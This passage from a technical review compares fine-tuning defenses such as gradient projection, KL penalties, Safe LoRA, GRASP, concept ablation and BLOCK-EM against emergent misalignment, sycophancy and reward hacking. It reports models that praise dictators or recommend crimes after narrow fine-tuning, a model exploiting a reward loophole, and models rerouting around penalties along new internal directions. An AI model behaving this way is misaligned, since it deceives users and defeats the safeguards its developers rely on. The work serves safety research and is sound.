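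OGPSA also beat replay, in contrast to many continual-learning results. When Sun and colleagues mixed 10,000 general examples into both stages of Qwen's training, the model's average safety score was 73.7 and its abilities score was 54.1, both lower than with OGPSA. Supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes with neither method, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA, and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay.

It is less clear why the projection sometimes improved safety. To first order, removing part of the safety gradient can only make the safety loss fall more slowly. Qwen's 6.3-point safety gain under DPO must therefore come from something else, such as a better path over many steps or less overfitting to the safety data.

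The reference gradients had to match the abilities they protected. In the DPO test on Qwen, SimpleQA accuracy was 1.6% without projection and 1.9% with only the helpfulness gradient, but 3.2% with only the truthfulness gradient. The gradients also had to be updated regularly. When Sun and colleagues never updated them, SimpleQA accuracy was 1.5%, no better than without projection, but updating them every five steps gave 3.4%. Small differences between settings may be noise. For example, scores on an instruction-following test were 61.2, 64.3, 61.9 and 63.4 as the sample for each direction grew from 50 to 200 examples.

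Another way to protect abilities is to train only a small LoRA adapter. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that safety training with LoRA already produces weight changes nearly at right angles to the main directions of the original weights, which would make explicit projection unnecessary. But in Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama's average score for abilities fell to 32.8 after both stages of training with LoRA, compared with 43.1 for ordinary training and 47.9 for OGPSA. Updates at right angles to the main weight directions can still raise the loss on general tasks.

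Layer-wise methods protect abilities in a similar way. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) does this in reinforcement learning by projecting safety updates away from the layer inputs that general reasoning data produces. GPM, which also protects layer inputs, scored 83.6 for safety and 54.5 for abilities in Sun and colleagues' supervised test on Qwen, close to OGPSA's 83.1 and 55.7. *SafeAnchor* (2026) addresses what it calls the inverse of OGPSA's problem. It projects the gradients of successive fine-tuning tasks away from a safety subspace, and retrains on safety data if the model still becomes less safe.

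Sun and colleagues do not explain why the constraint should be two-sided. A lower loss on helpful or truthful answers is desirable, so in theory a one-sided rule such as GEM's is better when the gradients are accurate. OGPSA's reference gradients come from small samples and are several steps old, which gives some reason to prefer the two-sided rule. Sun and colleagues did not test a one-sided version.

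### Is a KL penalty better than projection?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a 2025 post, researchers compared seven ways to prevent this and similar side effects, including projection, penalties, mixing in alignment data, and Safe LoRA, which edits the adapter after training.

Their projection was two-sided. At every step, it removed the task gradient's component along the gradient of the loss on alignment examples. Unlike SafeGrad, it did not add the alignment gradient afterward, so the model never trained on those examples directly.

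In one setting, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. They wanted the model to learn this advice but stay well behaved on other subjects. This was a test case for any behavior that is acceptable only in a narrow context. To preserve the model's good behavior elsewhere, they used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The other setting used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, trained on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. These answers were always correct, so the model learned to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy. It then also confirmed false claims about medicine and capital cities. The alignment examples corrected false claims about capital cities.

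A KL penalty on the alignment examples gave a better tradeoff between learning and alignment than the more elaborate methods. Simply mixing in the examples prevented the side effects only when the researchers weighted the examples so heavily that the model learned less of its task.

However, the alignment data may have put projection at a disadvantage. The 300 examples came from a preference dataset, and some of the preferred answers were good only compared with the rejected ones. The answers also didn't come from the model being trained. Projection takes its direction from these answers, so flaws in them can give it a poor direction. The KL penalty takes its targets from the original model's predictions instead. The researchers said it would be valuable to repeat the experiment with answers from the original model. A more varied safety dataset worked better when they mixed it into training.

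The penalty also had a weight to tune, while projection had no obvious parameter to vary and so gave only one result per experiment. Results varied widely between runs in the Gemma setting. Only alignment examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that subject, so a gradient from corrections about capital cities may have been a poor guide for any method.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) also tested a KL penalty, but not projection, in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. As in the medical test above, they measured whether the model could learn the narrow behavior without becoming misaligned in general. One of their methods mixes in harmless examples that the aligned model predicts much better than misaligned models do. Another,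 persona vectors, pushes the model's internal activations toward an "evil" direction during training, so that the weights do not need to move that way. The table averages the results over the four datasets.

| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions (%) | Misaligned answers, training subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| no defense | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| persona vectors | 0.8 | 22.8 |
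| mixing in random harmless examples | 2.2 | 35.5 |
| mixing in selected harmless examples | 1.0 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty greatly reduced general misalignment, but it also blocked much of the narrow behavior. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data itself, so it penalized any change in the answers that the model was supposed to learn. In a harmless test that gave the arithmetic operators new meanings, ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while training with the penalty reached at most 1%. On questions in Faroese, however, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% with ordinary training.

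The seven-method comparison and SafeGrad avoid this problem by computing the KL loss on separate alignment data. But the protection may not last, because Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that broad misalignment returns after a little more training without the penalty.

A penalty can also act on the model's internal activations. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (Du, Fan and colleagues, 2025) penalizes changes along a direction linked to refusals.

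### Correcting the weights after training

Safe LoRA, a 2024 method, edits the finished adapter instead of the gradients. It subtracts a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and treats the directions of this difference as a safety subspace. For each layer, it projects the adapter's update onto this subspace and replaces the update with the projection if the two are not similar enough.

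Safe LoRA reverses the usual procedure by keeping the part of an update inside the subspace and removing the rest. It also ignores the update's sign. Suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, and safety training changed its weights by (1, 0). An update of (−1, 0) would undo the safety training, but Safe LoRA keeps it unchanged because it lies inside the subspace. An update of (0, 1) may be harmless, but the projection removes it. A sign test is possible here because the weight difference points from the base model toward the aligned one.

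Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on harmless fine-tuning data and got mixed results. The table shows results for four of their 16 model-task combinations, using the most accurate version of each method.

| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA (%) | Accuracy, Safe LoRA (%) | Unsafe answers, LoRA (%) | Unsafe answers, Safe LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, math | 68.5 | 67.8 | 6.9 | 3.2 |
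| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.1 | 69.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B, math | 72.8 | 79.1 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.7 | 75.9 | 5.7 | 9.7 |

In the seven-method comparison, Safe LoRA did poorly against sycophancy. The researchers suspected that the difference between aligned and base weights captures refusals but not sycophancy, which the original safety training may even have strengthened.

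Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, argue that hard projection can discard information that the model needs for its task. Their method shrinks parts of the update instead of deleting them. It first finds the main input and output directions of the difference between aligned and base weights. It keeps the part of the update that lies in both sets of directions and divides the rest into three blocks. It then multiplies each of these blocks by

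1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E / (E₀ + 0.05 Eₜ)

Here E is the squared length of the block, E₀ is the squared length of the part CSULoRA keeps, and Eₜ is the squared length of the whole update. If E₀ is 10 and the other blocks have squared lengths of 10, 10 and 70, CSULoRA multiplies the two smaller blocks by 0.6 and the largest by about 0.18. No factor can fall below 1/21, or about 0.05. CSULoRA has the same sign problem as Safe LoRA, because an update that directly reverses the safety training lies mostly in the part CSULoRA keeps.

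They trained two models on 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. The table shows scores for following instructions and the percentage of harmful requests that the models did not refuse.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, instructions | Llama-3.2-3B, not refused | Gemma-3-4B, instructions | Gemma-3-4B, not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
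| ordinary LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

CSULoRA restored refusals on both models, but the results do not show that hard projection discards more task information. Safe LoRA followed instructions better than CSULoRA on Llama, and both followed them better than ordinary LoRA on Gemma. Safe LoRA did fail on safety on Llama, possibly because its threshold left too many layers unedited. The safety measure was also crude, since it searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and did not check whether the other answers were harmful.

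### Would the other design have given different results?

None of these experiments changes only the sign condition. SafeGrad and the projection in the seven-method comparison differ in whether they are one-sided or two-sided, but also in their safety loss, data and added gradient. CSULoRA compares two ways of editing finished weights, neither of which checks signs.

SafeGrad's measurements suggest that a two-sided version would have done about as well. With 25% harmful data, the task and safety gradients conflicted throughout training, so both rules would have changed the task gradient in the same way. With no harmful data, the cosine between them was 0.02, so a two-sided rule would have removed about 0.04% of first-order task progress. Since SafeGrad adds the safety gradient after the projection, the safety loss could still fall under either rule.

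The choice between one-sided and two-sided projection would matter more without the added gradient, especially when the task gradient keeps changing sign. In the earlier example with a safety loss of 5x², suppose the task gradient along x is sometimes −3 and sometimes 3. The safety gradient is zero at x = 0, so neither rule blocks the first step, which moves x to 0.03 or −0.03. A two-sided rule then blocks all further movement along x, including movement back to zero, so the damage remains. A one-sided rule blocks steps that would take x farther from zero but lets x return when the task gradient changes sign.

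## What happens when fine-tuning is barred from a misalignment direction?

A developer can also find the direction along which an unwanted behavior grows and remove it from every update, rather than computing a protected direction from safety examples. Experiments with this approach on emergent misalignment have had mixed results. GRASP, a two-sided method that blocks one direction in each weight matrix, left no measurable misalignment in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. In a study of a different model, a two-sided projection of the weight gradients made no difference. The results most likely differ because the two projections blocked very different directions, but neither study tested the other's direction.

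### How a narrow lesson spreads

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by recommending crimes or praising dictators. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but 6% on 48 questions that they registered in advance.

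The flaws in the code do not explain the effect by themselves, since *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models did not become broadly misaligned when the training data presented the insecure code as educational material. One explanation is that insecure code without such a reason suggests a malicious author, and the model adopts that persona everywhere. *Follow the Gradient* also cites evidence that different misaligned models converge toward a shared direction in their activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. If a few directions account for most of the misaligned behavior, blocking them might be enough to prevent it.

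*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Models learned the task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. A projection method therefore has to do better than early stopping.

### Removing chosen concepts from activations

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) prevents a model from using certain concepts while it learns. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) uses two tools to find these concepts. Principal component analysis finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks the activations into many simpler features. The researchers then read texts that strongly activated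 each direction and picked directions that seemed misaligned, such as those linked to violence or illegal activities.

During a new fine-tuning run, CAFT removes each chosen direction v from the activation vector h by replacing h with h − (v·h)v, assuming the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. This is the two-sided rule applied to activations instead of gradients. The projection also stops the gradient from flowing backward along v. After training, the model runs without the projection.

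CAFT, using directions from principal component analysis, reduced misalignment 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code. The chosen directions worked better than random ones. CAFT models were also less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples that had reached the same level of insecure coding, so CAFT did more than slow down learning. But people have to interpret the directions, and kh4dien and colleagues warn that the model may work around the blocked ones.

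### How GRASP finds and blocks a direction

GRASP, by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, finds its directions without anyone having to interpret them. It works in three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model normally with LoRA adapters, and save the final change ΔW to each weight matrix.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each ΔW, and keep only the first pair of singular vectors, u and v.
3. Discard the first fine-tune and train again from the original model on the same data. Before each optimizer step, replace each matrix's gradient G with G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

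v is a pattern in the matrix's input, and u is the output direction that the first fine-tune linked to it. GRASP blocks only the link between them. If u = v = (1, 0) and the gradient G has rows (5, 1) and (1, 2), the projected gradient has rows (0, 1) and (1, 2). Training can still change the matrix's output along u for other inputs, or its output in other directions for v. In a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, the projection removes one dimension out of about 26 million.

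GRASP relies on the first singular pair representing the persona and not the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues derive this from three assumptions:

- Every training example pushes the persona in the same direction, and only the strength of the push varies.
- The task is complex, so its average gradient spreads about evenly over many directions.
- The persona surprises the pretrained model, so its average push is much stronger than the task's.

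Let u* and v* be the persona's true directions, α the average strength of its push, m the length of the average task gradient and r the number of directions over which the task spreads. Then

|u·u*| |v·v*| ≥ 1 − 2m/(α√r) − noise

where the noise term shrinks as the dataset grows. If the persona's push is five times as strong as the task's and r = 16, the bound is 0.9 before noise. Blocking one of 16 equal task directions removes a quarter of the average task gradient's length, but only a sixteenth of its squared length, so first-order task progress falls by about 6%.

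GRASP depends most on the third assumption. Every weight change has a first singular pair, so if the task dominates the change, GRASP blocks part of the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest checking for a gap after the first singular value. In their two smaller models, the first direction held 60% and 63% of the weight change's squared length on average, and its singular value was more than twice the second. One direction therefore dominated in those models, but it may not have carried a persona.

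They also checked whether AdamW undid the projection. Across the 196 matrices of their medical-advice model, the average cosine between ΔW and uvᵀ fell from 0.718 in ordinary fine-tuning to 0.015 with GRASP, where the largest was 0.061. So with AdamW, the weights still moved very little along the blocked directions. The check does not cover other directions that could produce the same behavior.

### What GRASP did to misalignment and the task

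For the main test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code and collected 100 answers to each of eight general questions. The task score is the percentage of flawed code in answers to 1,000 new programming prompts. It was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded (%) | Misaligned, all answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
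| ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| labeled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| labeled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

After three epochs, GRASP kept 97% of the task improvement and gave no misaligned answers. The fairer baseline is a misalignment rate of 4.0% rather than 59.1%, because the higher figure includes incoherent answers. Even if all 800 GRASP answers were coherent, a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, so GRASP's advantage over CAFT, which had a rate of 0.5%, is less certain than it looks. GRASP also required an initial fine-tune that was then discarded, and it needed a third epoch to approach the task score of ordinary fine-tuning.

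The rows for a labeled direction use the same gradient projection, but the direction was found differently. A judge model sorted the first fine-tune's answers into aligned and misaligned, and the direction was the difference between the two groups' average activations. Misalignment was low after one epoch but almost back at the ordinary level after two. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned new directions for the persona, and *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports signs of similar rerouting around a penalty.

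A simpler possible explanation is that the one-epoch model had low misalignment partly because it was trained less. It had also learned much less of the task, and the comparison includes no unprotected model after one epoch. GRASP's three-epoch result is harder to explain this way, because that model had learned the task almost fully.

The other two tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B. In one, the model learned to give subtly wrong medical advice, and the style score measures how closely its answers to medical questions followed the training data. In the other, it trained on financial discussions from Reddit, 70% of which leaned politically right. The researchers then measured how often it gave right-leaning answers on topics such as immigration and healthcare, and how useful its financial advice was. Both scores run from 0 to 5.

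| Method | Medical: misaligned elsewhere (%) | Medical: style score | Political: right-leaning (%) | Political: advice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | – | – | 33.6 | 1.69 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7 | 2.28 | 47.3 | 0.77 |
| activation removal during training | 1.3 | 2.85 | 45.9 | 0.87 |
| activation removal during use | 0.3 | 1.18 | 41.6 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5 | 2.28 | 39.7 | 0.99 |

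On medical advice, GRASP cut an already low rate of misalignment about fivefold, from at most 22 misaligned answers to about four, without lowering the style score. Removing the direction during use instead gave a slightly lower rate, but the model then refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 with GRASP.

GRASP cut the political drift from 13.7 percentage points to 6.1. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also count the higher advice score as better task performance, but the original model scored 1.69, so fine-tuning made the advice worse under every method. A model that learned less from Reddit would also have stayed closer to the original model on both measures, so this test does not show that GRASP separated the political slant from the task.

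### A persona that gradient projection did not block

Nadaf looked for a persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, once after a prompt that described its writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations had to come from the descriptions. Repeating this for several subjects gave up to four persona directions at each of three layers.

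Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. In one set of runs, a projection removed the persona directions from the activations throughout training. In another, only the matrices that write into the residual stream were trainable, and the projection acted on their gradients. The table gives the share of answers to general questions that were misaligned and the share of answers on the training subject that showed the trained behavior.

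| Intervention during training | Misaligned answers (%) | Trained behavior (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none, all adapters trainable | 27.7 | 90.2 |
| persona removed from activations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| random directions removed from activations | 27.5 | 89.4 |
| none, only writing matrices trainable | 26.7 | 80.1 |
| persona removed from weight gradients | 26.6 | 81.9 |
| only the persona part of weight gradients kept | 11.5 | 50.7 |

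Removing the persona directions from the activations prevented misalignment on all 83 groups of test questions, even though the model ran without the projection during the test. After a second epoch, the misalignment rate was still only 0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the projection. Removing random directions was not enough to prevent misalignment, but this control is imperfect because the persona directions carry more of the model's activity than random ones do.

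Barring the direction also eliminated the whole trained behavior. Giving reckless financial advice may itself express the persona, so that neither can exist without the other. But Nadaf scored the trained behavior and the broader misalignment with the same alignment rating, so anything that raises alignment everywhere lowers both. We therefore can't tell from this result whether the intervention removed a harmful disposition or the ability to portray a reckless character.

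Projecting the weight gradients instead preserved the trained behavior but did not reduce misalignment. Nadaf therefore constrained a different set of weight directions, called the write core: eight output directions that three finished fine-tunes, on medical, financial and sports advice, had used heavily. In a new fine-tune without the constraint, 17.1% of the squared length of the trained output factors lay in this core, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. The constraint reduced this to 0.08%.

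Even so, misalignment barely changed. The main measure was the model's log-probability for a misaligned answer minus its log-probability for an aligned one. Blocking the write core lowered this by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for blocking eight random directions. The three finished fine-tunes had each raised the same kind of measure by about 30. The share of misaligned answers fell from 22.6% to 20.9%, which is less than the sampling error of roughly two points. The model's tendency to write villain dialogue and similar text on request fell sharply, from a score of 9.31 to 3.50, while the random constraint left it at 9.56.

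### Why the results may differ

A gradient projection works only if it blocks the changes that training uses. GRASP takes its direction from the fine-tune it is trying to correct, choosing the one with the largest weight change. In the medical model, that direction accounted for 60% of the change on average. Nadaf's persona directions came from activations before fine-tuning and accounted for only 0.3% of the weight change in the finished models, so blocking them barely constrained training. The write core lies between these two cases, but it used the same eight directions for every layer, whereas GRASP finds a separate pair for each matrix.

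It also matters where the projection acts. Suppose later layers respond to a persona activation p = wh, where w is a weight that writes along the persona direction and h is a signal from earlier layers. Both start at 1, the loss falls by one unit per unit increase in p, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one step, the results are:

| Projection | w | h | p without the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
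| none | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| on the gradient of w | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| on the gradient at p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| on the activation p | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Projecting the gradient of w still lets training raise p, because earlier layers can strengthen h, which the existing weight turns into more of the persona. Nadaf's weight projection may have left such a route open, because it blocked only weight changes that write along the persona directions. GRASP acts on seven matrices in every layer, so it can also limit the changes that strengthen h. Projecting the gradient at p stops the training signal before it reaches w or the weight that produces h.

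Casademunt later separated the two effects of CAFT, which changes both activations and gradients. One version subtracted the concept from the activations without blocking its gradient. Another blocked the gradient and left the activations alone. On one of the two models, changing only the activations worked almost as well as full CAFT. On the other, it did not reduce misalignment, while blocking only the gradient recovered most of full CAFT's benefit. Gradient projection can therefore work without changing the activations, at least when it is applied to the gradient at the activations rather than to the gradients of individual weight matrices. Casademunt calls the difference between the models an open question.

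The training data may explain why Nadaf's activation projection destroyed the task and CAFT did not. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, distinguish covert data, such as insecure code with no sign of harmful intent, from overtly harmful data, such as bad medical advice. They removed one persona direction from the activations of Qwen2.5-32B while fine-tuning it on insecure code. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, but only to 4.4% when they removed a random direction instead. The model wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time with the persona direction removed and 10.4% with the random direction removed.

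With covert data, the model may be able to learn the task without the persona. With overtly harmful advice, the task and persona overlap more, and Drake and Eberstadt found that steering training away from the persona increased misalignment. But GRASP kept the trained style on medical advice, so learning the task from overt data does not always require learning the persona. The model in the GRASP experiment was much smaller and rarely misaligned to begin with, which may have made the two easier to separate.

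Applying GRASP to Nadaf's model and financial data would test these explanations. A useful control would be to block the second singular direction of each weight change rather than a random direction, which would contain almost none of the change.

### Keeping only a trusted subspace

Blocking a few directions leaves all the others open. To reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead discard any part of the update outside a small trusted subspace, as described in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

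They first train briefly on clean examples and decompose the resulting weight change. If the columns of U are its first K output directions, they replace each later gradient G with

UΛUᵀG

where the diagonal matrix Λ weights each direction by its share of the K singular values. For singular values of 6, 3 and 1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A gradient with components of 1 along each of these directions and 5 elsewhere keeps components of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and loses the 5. As with Safe LoRA, an update that reverses the trusted change would also get through.

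Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with a loophole. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward that the loophole could inflate reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. With K = 1, this reward did not reach that level in 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, hacking did not become dominant in the first 200 steps. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole. Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization are two other methods for stabilizing training.

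| Method | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| trusted subspace, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| trusted subspace, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| trusted subspace, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

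The trusted subspace method preserved true performance, which collapsed under every other method. The methods' peak scores during training were much closer together, so stopping ordinary training at the right moment would have achieved most of the same result. But a developer would need a test without loopholes to recognize that moment.

The two-epoch scores may also overstate how well the larger subspaces work. If the batch size counts sampled answers, an epoch lasts about 95 steps, so these scores come from around step 190. Deng and colleagues report that K = 5 and K = 10 prevented hacking for a period that ends just after that.

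Part of the delay may come from slower learning in general, because the method discards most of the gradient and, for K above 1, shrinks what remains. The comparison includes neither a random subspace of the same size nor a lower learning rate, so it does not show how much the clean directions contributed. Deng and colleagues describe the choice of K as a tradeoff. Using a single direction delayed hacking longest but limited what the model could learn, while using ten gave the highest true reward but left more room for the model to learn the shortcut.

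## Is it better to block only increases in an unwanted behavior, or to push against it?

GRASP and concept ablation block movement both ways along a behavior direction. A developer who knows which end of the direction is harmful can instead block only increases in the behavior, or push it down. BLOCK-EM, which blocks only increases, worked well in short training runs. Pushing can work when it changes the model's weights, but it backfired when researchers pushed the activations away from a misaligned persona during training and then stopped.

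### How BLOCK-EM finds the features behind misalignment

*BLOCK-EM*, by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, prevents emergent misalignment by penalizing increases in a few internal features. The main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B and a sparse autoencoder that breaks the output of layer 20, out of 32, into about 131,000 features. The search for harmful features starts with an ordinary fine-tune on bad financial advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu compare this model with the original on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers:

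1. Measure how much fine-tuning changed each feature's average activation. Take the 250 largest increases and the 250 largest decreases.
2. Test whether each feature can cause misalignment. Push the original model's activations the way fine-tuning moved the feature, and check whether misalignment rises. Push the fine-tuned model's activations the opposite way, and check whether it falls. Keep about 80 features with the largest effects.
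3. For each of these, find the strongest push that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent. Rank the features by their effect at that strength and keep the best 20.

In causal tests, penalizing 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and penalizing the 20 features that had changed most reduced it only partly. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalty covered about 13 of the chosen features. But penalizing only the three features added when going from 10 to 13 had little effect, so the drop seems to depend on covering enough features together.

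### A one-sided penalty is not a one-sided projection

BLOCK-EM then trains again from the original model. At each step, it also runs a frozen copy of the original on the same examples and compares the features on the words of each answer. Let z be a feature's current activation and z₀ its activation in the original model. If the first fine-tune increased the feature, the penalty is

λ max(z − z₀, 0)²

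If the first fine-tune decreased the feature, z and z₀ swap positions in the penalty. BLOCK-EM averages these penalties over the answer's words, sums them over the 20 features and adds the total to the training loss.

This is a one-sided penalty in the loss, not a gradient projection, and the two can behave differently. Suppose z₀ = 1 and the task gradient along z is −3, so training pushes the feature up. The penalty's gradient is 2λ(z − 1) when z is above 1, so the two gradients cancel at z = 1 + 3/(2λ). With λ = 15, the feature settles at 1.1, whereas a one-sided projection would keep it at 1.

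BLOCK-EM's penalty limits the feature relative to the original model, while one-sided projection limits each step relative to the current model. If the feature has fallen to 0.6, the penalty allows it to return to 1, but a projection that blocks every increase prevents it from rising above 0.6. If the feature has risen to 1.2, the penalty pulls it back to 1.1, while the projection only prevents a further rise.

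### How well BLOCK-EM worked

After one epoch of ordinary training on financial advice, 40% of answers to a separate set of 29 general prompts were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. A penalty weight of 1,000 lowered this to 21% with almost no incoherent answers. A weight of 100,000 lowered it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent.

The penalty directly affects only layers up to layer 20, so later layers may adapt around it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze the later layers, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its level in ordinary training.

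They then used the same 20 features while training on six domains. With a penalty weight of 13,000, the average results relative to ordinary training were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| misalignment on general prompts | 93% lower |
| incoherent answers | 2.72 percentage points more |
| task performance | 4.14% lower |

The small loss of task performance is notable because the model had to learn to give bad advice or write vulnerable code in one domain without generalizing the harmful behavior. The features came from financial advice alone, which suggests that different kinds of bad advice strengthen some of the same features.

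A version with 42 features may have done even better, but *BLOCK-EM* gives conflicting figures for it. It gives the reduction in misalignment as 95% in one place and about 97% in another, and the increase in task performance as 25% in one place and 40% in another.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared BLOCK-EM with a KL penalty, steering during use, preventative steering, and inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts. BLOCK-EM gave a better tradeoff between safety and task performance than all four. But they did not test gradient projection or concept ablation, so their results do not show whether a one-sided penalty is better than those methods.

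### Would a two-sided penalty have worked as well?

A two-sided version would penalize the feature for moving in either direction, using λ(z − z₀)². *BLOCK-EM* does not test this version, though its appendices report two experiments with the signs.

In one experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu randomly swapped which features the penalty kept from rising and which it kept from falling. This substantially weakened the protection. In the other, they penalized only the features that fine-tuning had increased, or only those it had decreased. Both versions were weaker than the full penalty.

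They conclude that BLOCK-EM depends on the direction of movement and does more than shrink the features. The experiments show that a one-sided penalty needs the correct signs. But a penalty with the wrong sign allows harmful movement, so swapping signs is similar to leaving some features out, which also weakens the protection. A two-sided penalty would cover the harmful direction for every feature, so it might suppress misalignment just as well. But it would also block harmless movement, which might reduce task performance.

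### How misalignment returned

Over more epochs of training, misalignment gradually came back even with a strong penalty. With a penalty weight of 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the 20 features had not returned to their harmful levels, and some other part of the model had to be producing the behavior.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested several explanations for why misalignment returned despite the penalty. The features might have changed meaning during training, but the autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations accurately. This is weak evidence against this explanation, since accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature kept its role. Later layers might also have bypassed the penalty, but misalignment returned even when those layers were frozen.

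The evidence points instead to other directions at layer 20. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer-20 activations of each generated word with those of the original model, misalignment disappeared, no answers were incoherent, and 2% were refusals. The later layers had not changed, so they could not produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20 or earlier.

Repeating the feature search on the newly misaligned model found 20 more features. Steering with one of these changed misalignment by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 24 for the first set. Both figures count the increase in the original model and the decrease in the misaligned one.

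Penalizing a larger set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower during long training. Larger sets usually suppressed misalignment more, regardless of their source, so the result supports incomplete coverage as the explanation but does not show that the new features were especially important.

A two-sided penalty on the original 20 features would have left the same routes to misalignment open. With GRASP, there was no measurable misalignment after three epochs, perhaps because it blocks a direction in seven matrices of every layer, but it was tested on a different model and different training data. For long training, covering enough directions may matter more than whether the constraint is one-sided or two-sided.

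### Removing a component and then pushing

An older method combines two-sided projection with a push. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) trained a model to make predictions that reveal little about a protected attribute such as sex. A second model, the adversary, learns to guess the attribute from those predictions, and the main model learns to do its task while making the adversary's guesses worse.

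Let P be minus the adversary's loss, so that P rises when the adversary improves, and let a be its gradient with respect to the main model's parameters. The edited gradient is

u = g − (a·g / ‖a‖²) a + αa

where α sets the strength of the push. The middle term removes the task gradient's component along a, whatever its sign. The last term then lowers P by ηα‖a‖² per step, to first order.

Zhang and colleagues explain why the rule needs both the projection and the push. The projection keeps the task gradient from outweighing the push and helping the adversary. With the projection alone, no term would act to make the adversary worse, and noise in training would probably help the adversary.

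The table compares this rule with simpler ones for a = (1, 0) and α = 1. Adding the vector a without projection is the idea behind gradient negation, a 2017 technique that *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) tests again.

| Rule | u for agreeing g = (3, 4) | Change in P | u for conflicting g = (−3, 4) | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one-sided projection | (3, 4) | −3η | (0, 4) | 0 |
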